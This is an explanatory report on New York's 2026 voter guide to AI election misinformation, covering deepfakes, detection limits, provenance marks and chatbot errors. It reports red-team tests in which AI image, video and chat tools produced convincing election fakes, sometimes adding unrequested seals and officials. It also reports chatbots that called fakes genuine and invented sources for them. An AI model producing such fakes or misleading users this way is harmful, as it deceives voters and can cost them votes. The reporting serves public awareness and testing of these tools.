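# The New York Attorney General's 2026 Guide to AI Election Misinformation

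## What the guide says and how it changed since 2024

On 14 October 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James released an updated guide for voters about false election information made with artificial intelligence (AI). The first version dates from 2024, according to *AG James releases updated guide on AI election misinformation* (Katz, 2026). The update came out ten days before early voting, which ran from 24 October to 1 November, and twenty days before Election Day on 3 November. New Yorkers were electing members of Congress, statewide officers and state legislators. Many were also electing local officials, because a new law had moved many local races to even-numbered years.

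The guide covers two hazards: convincing fakes, in which a real person seems to say or do something that never happened, and chatbots that give voters the wrong date, place or rule. Two accounts describe the guide's contents in some detail. The local news site Fingerlakes1 published a staff report, *New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing* (2026), on the day of the release. Horner (2026) listed the recommendations one by one in *Election 2026 Hits the Homestretch*, a column for the advocacy group NYPIRG.

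### The office behind it

New York voters elect the attorney general, the state government's chief lawyer, every four years. Under section 63 of the state's Executive Law (New York State Senate, *General duties*), the attorney general prosecutes and defends cases in which the state has an interest and handles the legal business of state departments.

County boards of elections and New York City's own board run elections, not the attorney general, and the State Board of Elections supervises them. Under the New York State Senate's *State board of elections; general powers and duties*, the State Board can inspect a local board's procedures and order changes. The attorney general used to have a larger role. According to the New York State Archives' *Elections, State Board of*, the secretary of state administered elections and the attorney general enforced election law until 1974, when a reform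 prompted partly by Watergate created the State Board. The governor appoints the board's four commissioners on the recommendation of the major parties' chairs and legislative leaders.

State law forbids anyone to intimidate, deceive or obstruct voters, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibition against voter intimidation, deception or obstruction*, and the attorney general can sue over violations. The office also runs a telephone hotline at election time. For the June 2026 primary, its staff offered help with problems voting by mail or in person, according to the Yonkers Times' *Attorney General James Announces Election Protection Hotline Ahead of June Primary Elections* (2026). Before the 2024 election, James wrote to local boards and police to remind them of their duty to prevent voter intimidation, according to NY1's *New York AG on 2024 election protection hotline* (2024).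 But the boards hold the registration records and the lists of poll sites, which is why so much of the guide's advice ends with a referral to them.

James was also a candidate that November and won a third term with about 60% of the vote against the Republican Saritha Komatireddy, a former federal prosecutor. WAMC covered the race in *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026).

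### The terms

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they didn't. An example would be a video in which a county election commissioner appears to announce that early voting is over while it is still going on. Deepfakes of New York politicians had appeared before the first guide came out. City & State's *State AG warns of AI-driven election misinformation* described a fake audio recording from January 2024 in which Keith Wright, the Manhattan Democratic chair, seemed to make rude comments about a member of the State Assembly. In April of that year, a deepfake showed another member, Alex Bores, in a prison jumpsuit.

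A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to generate new text. AI answers in search engines also count. A voter is using a chatbot whether they ask ChatGPT where to vote early in Syracuse or type the question into Google and read the AI summary at the top.

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces fluently but without support in its sources, such as the address of a poll site that never existed. Chatbots also make other kinds of mistakes, such as repeating last year's deadline from an outdated web page. A voter reading the answer can't easily tell which kind of mistake the chatbot has made.

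Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. New York's polls closed at 9 p.m. on 3 November 2026, for example. Telling a neighbor that they closed at 8, even by honest mistake, was misinformation and could make the neighbor miss the last hour of voting. It was also disinformation if the speaker was a campaign worker who knew the right time and wanted to keep the other side's supporters at home.

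"Voting logistics" means the facts a person needs to vote: eligibility, registration, deadlines, places, hours and methods. "Official source" means the State Board of Elections or a county board (in New York City, the city board).

### The advice, item by item

The guide's bluntest recommendation is that voters should not rely on chatbots to answer questions about elections or voting. James's office explained that chatbots had given information for the wrong city or state, incorrect deadlines and voting requirements that do not exist, all in a confident tone, Fingerlakes1 reported. The office tested several chatbots in 2024 and found frequent errors, according to LI Life Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*.

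The advice is broader than those reasons support. "Elections or voting" includes questions about where two candidates stand on rent control, and wrong answers about poll sites don't show how well chatbots handle those. Horner, who passes on the recommendation, also thinks chatbots could make it much easier for people to find what they need to choose a candidate. The advice is also hard to follow in practice, because search engines put AI answers on the results page unprompted, and a voter looking for the county board's website may well read one.

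The guide next warns voters not to assume that something is real because it looks or sounds real. Examples that Fingerlakes1 took from the guide include false voting instructions, threats meant to keep people at home, and robocalls (automated phone calls) with a simulated voice. A forger can also make a message look like a government notice. *Can AI help spread false voting info?* (Bolt, 2026) likewise warns that AI can make a message look or sound like it comes from an official person or source. A forged notice that depicts no one is not strictly a deepfake, but it can just as easily send a voter to the wrong polling place.

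James's office cautions that AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made a file, are not always accurate. They can miss a fake or flag a genuine recording, so failing to detect AI is only weak evidence that a file is genuine.

New York law requires political communications that contain realistic deceptive depictions to carry a label saying that the images, sound or video have been manipulated. The office warned that fakes circulating online may lack this label. A person who wants to fool voters has no reason to add one, so a missing label does not show that content is real. Horner pointed out that casual viewers sometimes miss the label even when it is there.

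The guide also asks voters to be especially wary of election content that is emotional, shocking or surprising. Krishnan Pillaipakkamnatt, a computer scientist at Hofstra University, had given Newsday (2024) one reason for such caution. In a charged election, he said, people want to believe that the other party is evil, and they readily accept falsehoods. But strong emotion is a better warning sign of fakes about candidates than of fakes about voting procedure. A dull text message with a wrong deadline would not put a reader on guard, and it could do more direct damage than a lurid video.

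The guide also advises voters not to share suspicious material until they have confirmed it, and to encourage others to check too. This mostly protects other people. The advice only works if a voter already has doubts, so people who don't suspect a fake will still share it in good faith.

The guide advises voters to verify any information about voting in calls, texts and other messages with an official source. Fingerlakes1 reported that this applies to every channel, including postcards and lawn signs, because not all misinformation comes from AI. This may be the most useful advice in the guide, because voters only have to check whether the date or address is right, not whether a machine made the message. The State Board's online lookup tool gives a voter's registration status, poll site and ballot status. Even a correct address may be for the wrong voting period, since early-voting sites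 are often different from Election Day sites, as Horner noted.

Finally, voters should report false information to the attorney general's office, especially about when, where or how to vote. They can also file a complaint about manipulated media that lacks the required label.

### From 2024 to 2026

Most of this was already in the first version, which James released in September 2024 as "Protecting New York voters from AI-generated election misinformation". According to Newsday, it advised people to be skeptical of what they encounter online and over the phone, take special care with sensational content, verify information before sharing it, avoid relying on chatbots (including Google's AI overview) and report falsehoods. In an open letter published with it, James wrote, "We all want to trust our eyes and ears", and urged New Yorkers to be on their guard.

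According to NY State of Politics, the 2024 version's tips included looking for unnatural appearance and movement and for unusual lighting and audio. By October 2026, the office held that a more sophisticated fake may show none of these clues, so polish is not evidence that a message is authentic. Horner's list contains no clues for spotting a fake, only the statement that fakes "may have no obvious flaws".

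The change looks small, but it affects what a voter can conclude from examining a video carefully. An odd shadow or a mismatched voice is still some reason for suspicion, but finding no flaw is less reassuring when fewer fakes have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten fakes have a visible flaw and genuine videos never do. A voter who looks carefully and finds none can then cut the odds that the video is fake to a tenth of what they were. If only one fake in ten has a flaw, the same check lowers the odds by just a tenth, yet a voter who learned the old list may come away far more reassured than that. Advice about clues can therefore do harm once the clues become rare, because people keep treating their absence as a sign that a video is genuine. How rare the clues had become by 2026 would have to be measured. Ashley (2026), in *Voter vigilance key as AI election misinformation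 gets more realistic*, reported two days after the release that AI-made election content was becoming more realistic and more common.

One clue in the 2024 guide was that no established news outlet had reported the content. This clue does not depend on how the content looks or sounds, so it remains useful as image generators improve. However, it is slow and of little use for a rumor about a single poll site that no newsroom would cover. According to accounts of the 2026 version, voters are to rely mostly on official sources for this kind of confirmation. That works well for voting logistics but poorly for fakes of candidates, because a board of elections can confirm an address but cannot tell a caller whether a candidate for Congress really said what a video shows.

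In 2024 the guide was part of a campaign that also addressed social media companies. The month before its release, James had written to the largest ones to ask what they were doing about AI misinformation, and her office had also written a report and held a symposium on the subject. Two years later, Horner saw little evidence that the major companies were doing enough and concluded that voters had to protect themselves. If he is right, the guide's advice to individuals matters more than it did in 2024.

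Other states issued similar guidance before the 2024 election, and some of it anticipated New York's revision. The Arizona Attorney General's *Protecting Arizona Voters From AI-Generated Election Misinformation* (2024) has nearly the same title as New York's guide and much the same list of clues. It exempts "AZ BallotBot", on the state's own voting website, from its warning about chatbots, so its objection is to chatbots that election officials do not run. The Illinois Attorney General, Kwame Raoul, gave the most detailed clues, including strange hands and rooms with too many doors, but added that their absence does not guarantee that content is real. Raoul also told voters not to rely on detection software or AI disclosures, which is close to New York's 2026 position. For depictions of people, the Illinois guide fills the gap left by the election boards by suggesting that voters check whether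 legitimate news outlets are reporting the content, or whether its subject or supposed source has shared it. New Jersey's attorney general issued guidance jointly with the secretary of state, who is the state's chief election official. The New Jersey Attorney General's *As 2024 Presidential Election Approaches, Lt. Governor Way and Attorney General Platkin* (2024) announced it along with a campaign to teach residents which sources of election information to trust.

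### The reasoning behind the advice

Bullard (2026), in *New publication urges skeptical approach to election information produced by artificial intelligence*, summed up the New York guide as a warning about deepfakes and hallucinations joined to tips for verifying information with official sources. Laid out as an argument, it needs four premises:

1. Fakes can pass as real. Voters who judge an image, recording or video by how it looks or sounds will sometimes take a deepfake for the genuine thing.
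2. Chatbots err on voting facts. They give wrong answers about voting logistics often enough that a voter should not act on one without checking.
3. Such errors can cost a vote. A person who believes a wrong date, place or rule may fail to cast a ballot that counts.
4. Skepticism and official checking reduce the harm. Voters who doubt what they come across, and who confirm it with an official source, end up better off than voters who do neither.

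A single convincing deepfake would make the claim about fakes true, but voters need to know how common such fakes are. That matters more for some of the advice than for the rest. Looking up a poll site takes a couple of minutes, so even a low rate of error from chatbots or forged messages would justify it. Distrusting every striking video of a candidate has a much bigger downside if most of those videos are genuine, because the voter rejects true information along with the false.

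The harm from an error depends on when the voter discovers it. Fingerlakes1 gave the examples of going to the wrong poll site and missing a deadline. Someone who reaches the wrong site at noon on Election Day has nine hours to find the right one, but at 8:45 p.m. there may be no time left. Someone who misses the registration deadline can no longer register for that election. A count of wrong answers would not by itself give the number of lost votes, because many people who get a bad answer will find out in time or were never going to act on it.

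The last premise combines an act, checking, with an attitude, skepticism, and a voter can have one without the other. Checking replaces a doubtful claim with a correct one, provided that the board's information is right and the voter can get it. Skepticism alone only reduces belief, and unless people direct it well, it also reduces belief in accurate messages, including the real postcard from the county board. A voter who becomes more suspicious and checks nothing might end up less sure of a poll site that was correct all along. A fair test of a warning therefore has to measure how it changes people's belief in true messages as well as in fakes.

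## Deepfakes and whether a voter can recognise them

James's office warned voters in 2026 that a sophisticated fake may show no visible flaw. This is roughly what one would expect, because developers keep removing the mistakes that gave earlier fakes away. Researchers have tested how well both people and software can still detect fakes.

### How the tools make a picture or a voice

Most image generators released since 2022 are diffusion models, which build a new picture out of random noise rather than cutting and pasting from stored photographs. To train one, engineers collect a very large set of captioned pictures. A program adds a little random noise to each picture, then more, until only noise remains. A neural network then takes the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the noise that the program added.

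In symbols, let x be the original picture and ε the noise. The picture at noise level t is

x_t = √(a_t) · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as t rises. Training adjusts the network until the average squared difference between the true noise and its estimate is as small as possible.

To generate an image, the program reverses this process. An encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers that the network can use. Starting from pure noise, the program uses the network to estimate which part is noise given the prompt, subtracts some of that noise, and repeats. After a few dozen rounds, a picture remains. Some newer generators instead predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. Both methods produce whatever looks plausible for the prompt, without checking it against real events.

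Video generators apply the same idea to a whole block of frames at once, so a face keeps its shape from one frame to the next. Many can also animate a still photograph, which helps people forge videos of politicians, since every officeholder has an official portrait.

Voice cloning also depends on a network trained on thousands of hours of other people's speech. From this the network learns how speech works in general and how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm. Given a recording of a new speaker, an encoder reduces the voice to a list of numbers that in effect places it among the voices in the training data. Another network uses those numbers to generate the sound of a new text in that voice, and a final stage turns the result into an audio file. The recording can be short because it only has to supply those numbers. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that their system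 VALL-E could imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio, and politicians usually have hours of audio online.

The well-known flaws of early fakes came from the same process. The network had no rule that a hand has five fingers. It learned from pictures in which hands are small, bent or half hidden and the number of visible fingers varies, so training penalised an extra finger very little. Lettering failed for a related reason, since an error too small to notice on a cheek can turn a word into nonsense. Early video tools also kept track of too little from frame to frame, so an earring could vanish when the head turned.

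Larger networks, better captions and joint processing of frames have removed most of these flaws. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* says readers will now rarely see six fingers or an unattached earlobe. Text was a giveaway until a couple of years ago, but Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, now calls it "super convincing" in an interview about the center's tests of AI tools (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). Some of the old flaws remain. As late as October 2026, Meta AI gave the center's researchers a fake government order with some garbled words.

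Newer fakes are more likely to get facts wrong than anatomy. A generator can draw a convincing polling place without any record of what a particular school's gym looks like, or a convincing letterhead for an office that does not exist. Someone who knows the gym might notice the mistake, but a voter across the county would not, and examining the image more closely doesn't reveal this kind of error.

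### What counts as a deepfake

Much of what deceives voters is not a deepfake, either because nobody used AI to make it or because it depicts no real person. Checks designed to find AI can't catch deceptive material made without it.

The robocall that imitated Joe Biden was a deepfake in the full sense. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls in what sounded like the president's voice, urging them to stay out of a write-in campaign for Biden and "save your vote" for the general election. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), this was the first known use of a cloned voice at significant scale to deter Americans from voting. A political operative later admitted commissioning the audio, which reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

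The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, fined the operative, Steve Kramer, $6 million in September 2024 because the calls carried a falsified caller ID. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted them, had agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. Kramer said he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, and the defense argued that the primary was not a real one because the national party had not sanctioned it.

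The call was also hard to judge by ear. An ordinary phone line cuts off high and low frequencies, which can carry audible traces of synthesis, and people are used to politicians sounding a little odd in recorded messages. But the call's central suggestion, that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November, was false. Voters could have checked this with an election office without knowing whether the voice was real.

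An election board could not have helped voters check the New York fakes of 2024. Listeners to the fake Keith Wright recording could judge it only by the style of the remarks, because no public record exists of what a party leader didn't say in private. Melissa Mark-Viverito, a former speaker of the City Council, told Politico at the time that she had at first thought the recording was real. The deepfake of Alex Bores as a prisoner was easier to check, since jailing a sitting legislator would leave court records and a great deal of news coverage.

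Crude edits can do the same damage without AI. PolitiFact found that many viral pieces from the 2024 campaign were what experts call cheap fakes, meaning authentic content deceptively edited without AI. The best-known example is from 2019, when someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk. An AI detector that works perfectly should classify that video as not made by AI, and a voter may then take it for genuine.

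A real video can mislead voters without any editing if its caption is false. Surveillance video from an arena in Atlanta showed election workers counting ballots in November 2020. Supporters of Donald Trump spread it with the claim that the workers were pulling suitcases of fake ballots from under a table. The supposed suitcases were ordinary ballot containers, but viewers could not have known that from the video alone.

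AI-made stock scenes also fall outside the definition of a deepfake, because they depict nobody in particular. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), which reports on fake election pictures, is illustrated with a picture of an election worker preparing a ballot scanner in Washington, captioned as AI-generated. If somebody reposts the picture without the caption and claims that the worker is tampering with the scanner, it becomes false evidence of a crime, but it is still not a deepfake in the strict sense.

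Parody is harder to exclude from the definition. In June 2026 a group called Citizens for Sanity released an attack ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, wears a dress and sings an altered version of "My Favorite Things", according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). The ad is a deepfake by the wording of the definition, but few viewers would think it showed a real event, and its makers presumably did not expect them to, so any damage comes from ridicule.

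The Ossoff video of November 2025 is hard to classify as either parody or forgery. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for Jon Ossoff's Senate seat in Georgia, posted a clip in which Ossoff seems to say that he has just voted to keep the government shut down and that he could never say no to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. A columnist for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) heard about it from a friend who couldn't believe Ossoff had said it. The columnist thought the video looked real enough, since it used the senator's official portrait, but found the words so over the top that it was "not entirely clear" whether it was authentic. Duke (2025), in *Video of Senator Jon Ossoff Saying He Voted To Keep Government Shutdown*, pointed out a small disclaimer at the bottom disclosing the use of AI. Some people were still unsure, despite the disclaimer, the exaggerated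 script and the opponent's name on the account. Whether a clip is parody depends partly on who is watching and on how much of this context is still attached when it reaches them.

### How readily the tools make election fakes

Companies block some requests for political fakes, even when their tools could make them. The Brennan Center tested these blocks between February and August 2026 for its study "Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?". It asked popular AI tools for pictures, video and audio that would seem to support recurring false election claims, such as those about rigged voting machines and noncitizen voting. It then asked chatbots whether the results were authentic.

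Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool produced convincing false content. The results included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. Norden told Hendrix that the tools often added persuasive details that nobody had asked for, including government seals and real officials. Most of these pictures are AI-made scenes or forged documents rather than strict deepfakes, though the ones with real officials in them do count as deepfakes.

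"Every tool" means only that each one made such material at least some of the time, so a tool that blocked nine requests in ten would count the same as one that blocked none. Most chatbots declined to help with the material in bulk, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, did help. One of Grok's answers included a note that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. The video tool Runway partly blocked a request for a scene of tampering with mail ballots, producing the scene with ordinary mail instead. Ahmed, who worked on the study, thinks an outright refusal would sometimes be better.

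In October the center repeated its spring tests on six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported real safety improvements at only one company. According to EconoTimes's summary, two generators had made convincing fakes easier to produce, and the others had changed little. Google's Gemini drew more realistic pictures than in the spring and no longer put a visible watermark on them. Meta AI produced a fake executive order restricting mail voting, a request it had blocked in April. These mixed results don't show much of a trend, and "more willing than ever" is a strong title for them, but two major products got worse in the last weeks before an election.

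OpenAI was the company that improved. In the first round, ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes, and two versions of it treated the same fake Homeland Security memo differently. By October it consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirms that this is deliberate. The company says that since an update on 20 October it has applied a drawn style to images that depict election interference or may discourage voting, so that nobody mistakes an imagined scene for documentary evidence.

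Eight days later, OpenAI did much worse in a different test. NewsGuard, a firm that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked the company's new image generator for pictures supporting false claims about candidates in the midterms. The generator produced them 80% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026).

The subject of the requests explains how both results can be true. The cartoon rule covers election interference and discouragement from voting. A realistic picture of a candidate in an invented embarrassing situation shows no ballots and doesn't directly discourage anyone from voting. OpenAI prohibits using its products for campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, but that rule governs what users do with the pictures and doesn't by itself stop the generator from making one.

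In spring 2024, by contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), an advocacy group, ran 40 prompts on each of four image generators and found all of them particularly vulnerable to requests about voting, while only some made false pictures of candidates. Three of the four made misleading pictures of voters and ballots despite having a specific policy against election disinformation.

NewsGuard has run similar tests on several products, usually with 20 or 30 false claims per test. In August 2024 it compared three image generators. *OpenAI’s Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) tested the video generator Sora 2 on 20 claims, five of which came from Russian disinformation operations. *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) tested Nano Banana Pro within two weeks of its release, on claims about politicians, public health and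 well-known brands.

| Date of report | Tester | Tool | Requests that produced a false picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Four generators together | 41% of 160 |
| March 2024 | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Midjourney alone | 65% of 40 |
| August 2024 | NewsGuard | Grok | 16 of 20 |
| August 2024 | NewsGuard | Midjourney | 9 of 20 |
| August 2024 | NewsGuard | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 2 of 20 |
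| October 2025 | Rubinson and Chomnalez | Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 16 of 20 |
| December 2025 | Chomnalez and Rubinson | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 30 of 30 |
| October 2026 | NewsGuard | OpenAI's new image generator | 80% |

These samples are small, so with 16 successes in 20 tries, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The claims also changed from test to test, so the table can't establish a precise trend. But the jump for OpenAI's image generators, from 10% to 80%, is too large to attribute to chance. A policy change probably explains part of it. DALL-E 3 rejected requests that named public figures, and OpenAI dropped that blanket rule in March 2025, when it brought a new image generator to ChatGPT.

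The companies have said little in reply to the tests. After the 2024 comparison, OpenAI sent NewsGuard a link to a technical document about DALL-E 3's safeguards. The press office of X, where users reach Grok, sent an automated message that read, "Busy now, please check back later." Midjourney did not immediately respond. Norden said in August 2026 that the Brennan Center had contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published, and that they had been receptive to talking. Norden also said that technology companies had signed an accord on AI and elections in Munich before the 2024 elections, but that its website seemed to have disappeared. In June 2026, Tech Policy Press reported that Google was pointing to its written search and advertising policies against deception, particularly manipulated media. By October, Gemini no longer used a visible watermark.

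All of these tests measure what happens when somebody asks for a fake, not how many people ask or how many voters see the result. They mainly show that voters can't count on mainstream products to refuse to make a convincing fake, and so can't assume that a forger needs special skill.

### What people can see and hear

Researchers usually test whether people can recognise deepfakes by showing them a mix of real and fake items, often half and half, and asking which is which. With an even split, guessing is right about 50% of the time. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi, Schröter and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. The interval includes 50%, so the pooled result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

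| Kind of item | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |

The intervals are wide because results vary so much between studies. A clumsy face swap is easier to spot than a polished one, so an average over both doesn't describe either very well. Most of the fakes in those papers also predate the generators of 2025 and 2026, so the figures probably overstate people's ability to recognise deepfakes today.

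A much larger single experiment on images found slightly better accuracy. Roca and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft reported on an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments and were right 62% of the time. People did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, so faces seem to help them judge. Pictures of drop boxes, ballot boxes and polling places often have no clear face in them, which may make fakes of these scenes harder for voters to recognise.

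*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that when people heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to say whether a voice was AI-made, they recognized a clone as fake only about 60% of the time. The first figure may matter more for a robocall, because a voter who picks up the phone isn't thinking about whether the voice is synthetic and takes it to be the president's.

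Deepfakes of well-known politicians might be easier to recognise, because voters have heard these politicians so often. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants on real and fabricated speeches by Biden and Trump. People told real from fake better with sound and video than from a transcript alone, and they relied more on how the politician spoke than on what he said. Fakes made with a state-of-the-art synthetic voice were harder to catch than those made with a voice actor's imitation. Vocal cues are less help with a county legislator whose voice most constituents have never heard.

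So how an item looks and sounds is only weak evidence of whether it is fake. Suppose a person correctly identifies 60% of fakes and 60% of genuine items. They call 60% of fakes "fake", but also 40% of genuine items, so their verdict of "fake" should raise the odds that an item is fake by half. If one video in a hundred is fake, a video that this person judges fake still has only about a 1.5% chance of being one, and almost everyone who thinks they have spotted a fake is more confident than that.

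Participants in the experiments also have an advantage over ordinary viewers, because they are told to expect fakes and look for them. Somebody scrolling through a feed gets no such warning and watches a clip for a few seconds on a small screen. But that person can see who posted it and read the replies, which most experiments leave out. The meta-analysis found that training, feedback or help from software raised average accuracy to about 65%, so people with such help still misjudged about one item in three.

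### AI detectors

Engineers train AI detectors on many real and AI-made files, and the detectors learn which statistical traces separate the two, including some too faint for a person to see. They can work very well on material similar to their training files. In the Microsoft quiz, the company's own detector scored above 95% on pictures that people got right 62% of the time.

Detectors have a harder time with deepfakes in real circulation because platforms compress files, people crop them, and the forger may have used a generator that wasn't in the detector's training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, the leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video,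 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older academic test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but the best one for video was right about 78% of the time, compared with the roughly 90% that the study estimated for forensic analysts.

Even a much better detector would mislead many of the people who used it on everything they saw, because of simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the political videos in a voter's feed are fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 5% of the genuine videos. Out of 10,000 videos, 100 are fake and 9,900 are genuine:

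- The detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes.
- It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine videos.
- Of the 585 flagged videos, 90 are fake, or about 15%.

In general, if p is the share of fakes, s the share of fakes that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged file is fake is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is small, false alarms outnumber detected fakes because there are so many more genuine files. A voter who trusted every flag in this example would reject more than five genuine videos for each fake. A candidate caught on a genuine recording could also cite a false alarm to reporters as evidence that the recording was fake.

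The same detector is more useful when there is already good reason for doubt. If a newsroom used it only on tips it found suspicious, and half of those were fake, 95% of the flags would be correct. That may be why detectors are more useful to professionals, who choose what to run them on and can follow up on a result, than to someone checking their feed.

Many voters will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real instead of using a detector. The Brennan Center tested chatbots on the fakes from its own study, and Norden called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at the task. They often described AI-made pictures as real, including pictures made with their own company's tools. Some answers tied a picture to a news event or credited it to a real photographer. In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) also found that several chatbots gave it misinformation about fake content and false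 claims circulating online, in some cases even after Full Fact had published on them.

A wrong answer of this kind does more harm than an AI detector's bare percentage because it comes with a story. A voter who was doubtful enough to ask can now pass on the picture with the names of a supposed photographer and event.

### Provenance marks

Provenance marks avoid guesswork by recording a file's origin when it is created. They come in two kinds, and many companies now use both.

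A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In an image, the generator changes the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, and software designed to detect the pattern can check for it later. Because the pattern runs through the whole picture, it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. Google's SynthID works this way, and OpenAI adopted it in 2026 for images made through ChatGPT and other OpenAI products. A watermark holds little information, often not much more than an indication that the content came from a particular system.

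Signed file data accompanies the picture. Under the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, the software that makes a file attaches a record of what made it and when. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of the contents and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes a pixel or rewrites the record, the fingerprint or signature no longer matches. The record can hold far more information than a watermark, including later edits.

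The record is also very easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, and many platforms and messaging apps strip it when a user uploads a picture, often for privacy or to reduce file size. The signature protects the record from forgery but doesn't prevent its removal. Watermarks are harder to remove, but heavy editing or a deliberate attack can still destroy them. Neither method helps when the forger runs a freely downloadable generator and turns marking off. Neither could have helped the New Hampshire voters who heard a voice on the phone in 2024, because they had no file to inspect.

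A voter can therefore learn a good deal from a mark that is present, but very little from a missing one. Even a mark that is present shows only where a video came from, not whether the claims made about it are true. The old video from Atlanta could carry a valid signature from the camera that filmed it and still be posted with the caption about suitcases.

California has tried to make the marks universal. Its AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put provenance data into the images they generate and to offer the public a free tool for detecting those images. But Norden told Hendrix that the law doesn't require one company's marks to be readable by another company's tool. A voter who doesn't know which generator made a picture would have to try each company's checker. OpenAI's public checker, for example, looks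 for C2PA records and for SynthID watermarks that originate from OpenAI. The company says that provenance tools are not a complete answer to election deception.

A chatbot could check for these marks on the voter's behalf, if it can read them. The Brennan Center repeated its recognition test after California's labelling law took effect. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) reported on 5 October that most chatbots were not looking for the digital labels the law requires. The information was often in the file, but the chatbots judged the picture by its appearance, a method that also works badly for people.

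Gemini was the exception in the center's August tests. It read the file data after the law took effect, and its accuracy improved. It also answered more carefully. It reported whether the data marked the picture as AI-made and, when there was no such mark, told the user to look for other sources before deciding, which is about all a missing mark can justify. The California law does not require the other companies' chatbots to do the same.

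## Chatbot errors about voting: causes and measured rates

A chatbot answering a voting question can invent a fact, repeat an outdated one, give the rule for the wrong place, copy a false statement from a page it cites, or leave out something the voter needs. These failures have different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) says it is a category error to call every wrong chatbot answer a hallucination, as people tend to do. That objection is mostly right for voting questions, because a deadline that was correct in 2024 is not an invention, and neither is a list of candidates that a chatbot copied accurately from a bad website.

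### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far, and the program picks one of the likelier tokens. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, then

P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

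Training raises the probability that the model gives to text people really wrote. Models learn many facts this way, because correct statements of a well-known fact usually outnumber wrong ones. But no step in the formula checks whether the answer is true. If the training text states a deadline thousands of times, the right date gets nearly all the probability, but if the text hardly mentions it, the probability spreads across many dates that would fit the sentence, and the program still picks one. The sentence is equally fluent in both cases, which explains the confident tone that James's office complained about. *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit* (Jang, McGregor and Neill, 2026) evaluated ChatGPT's answers about the 2024 elections. "Bullshit" is also a philosophical term for talk produced without concern for whether it is true.

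Training text ends at a cutoff date, usually months before the company releases the model, so the model alone has no record of a law passed last week. For this reason most chatbots can now search the web before they answer:

1. Software, often the model itself, determines whether the question needs a search.
2. The model turns the question into search queries.
3. A search engine returns pages, and software selects passages from them.
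4. The model generates an answer from the question and the passages together, usually with links to the pages.

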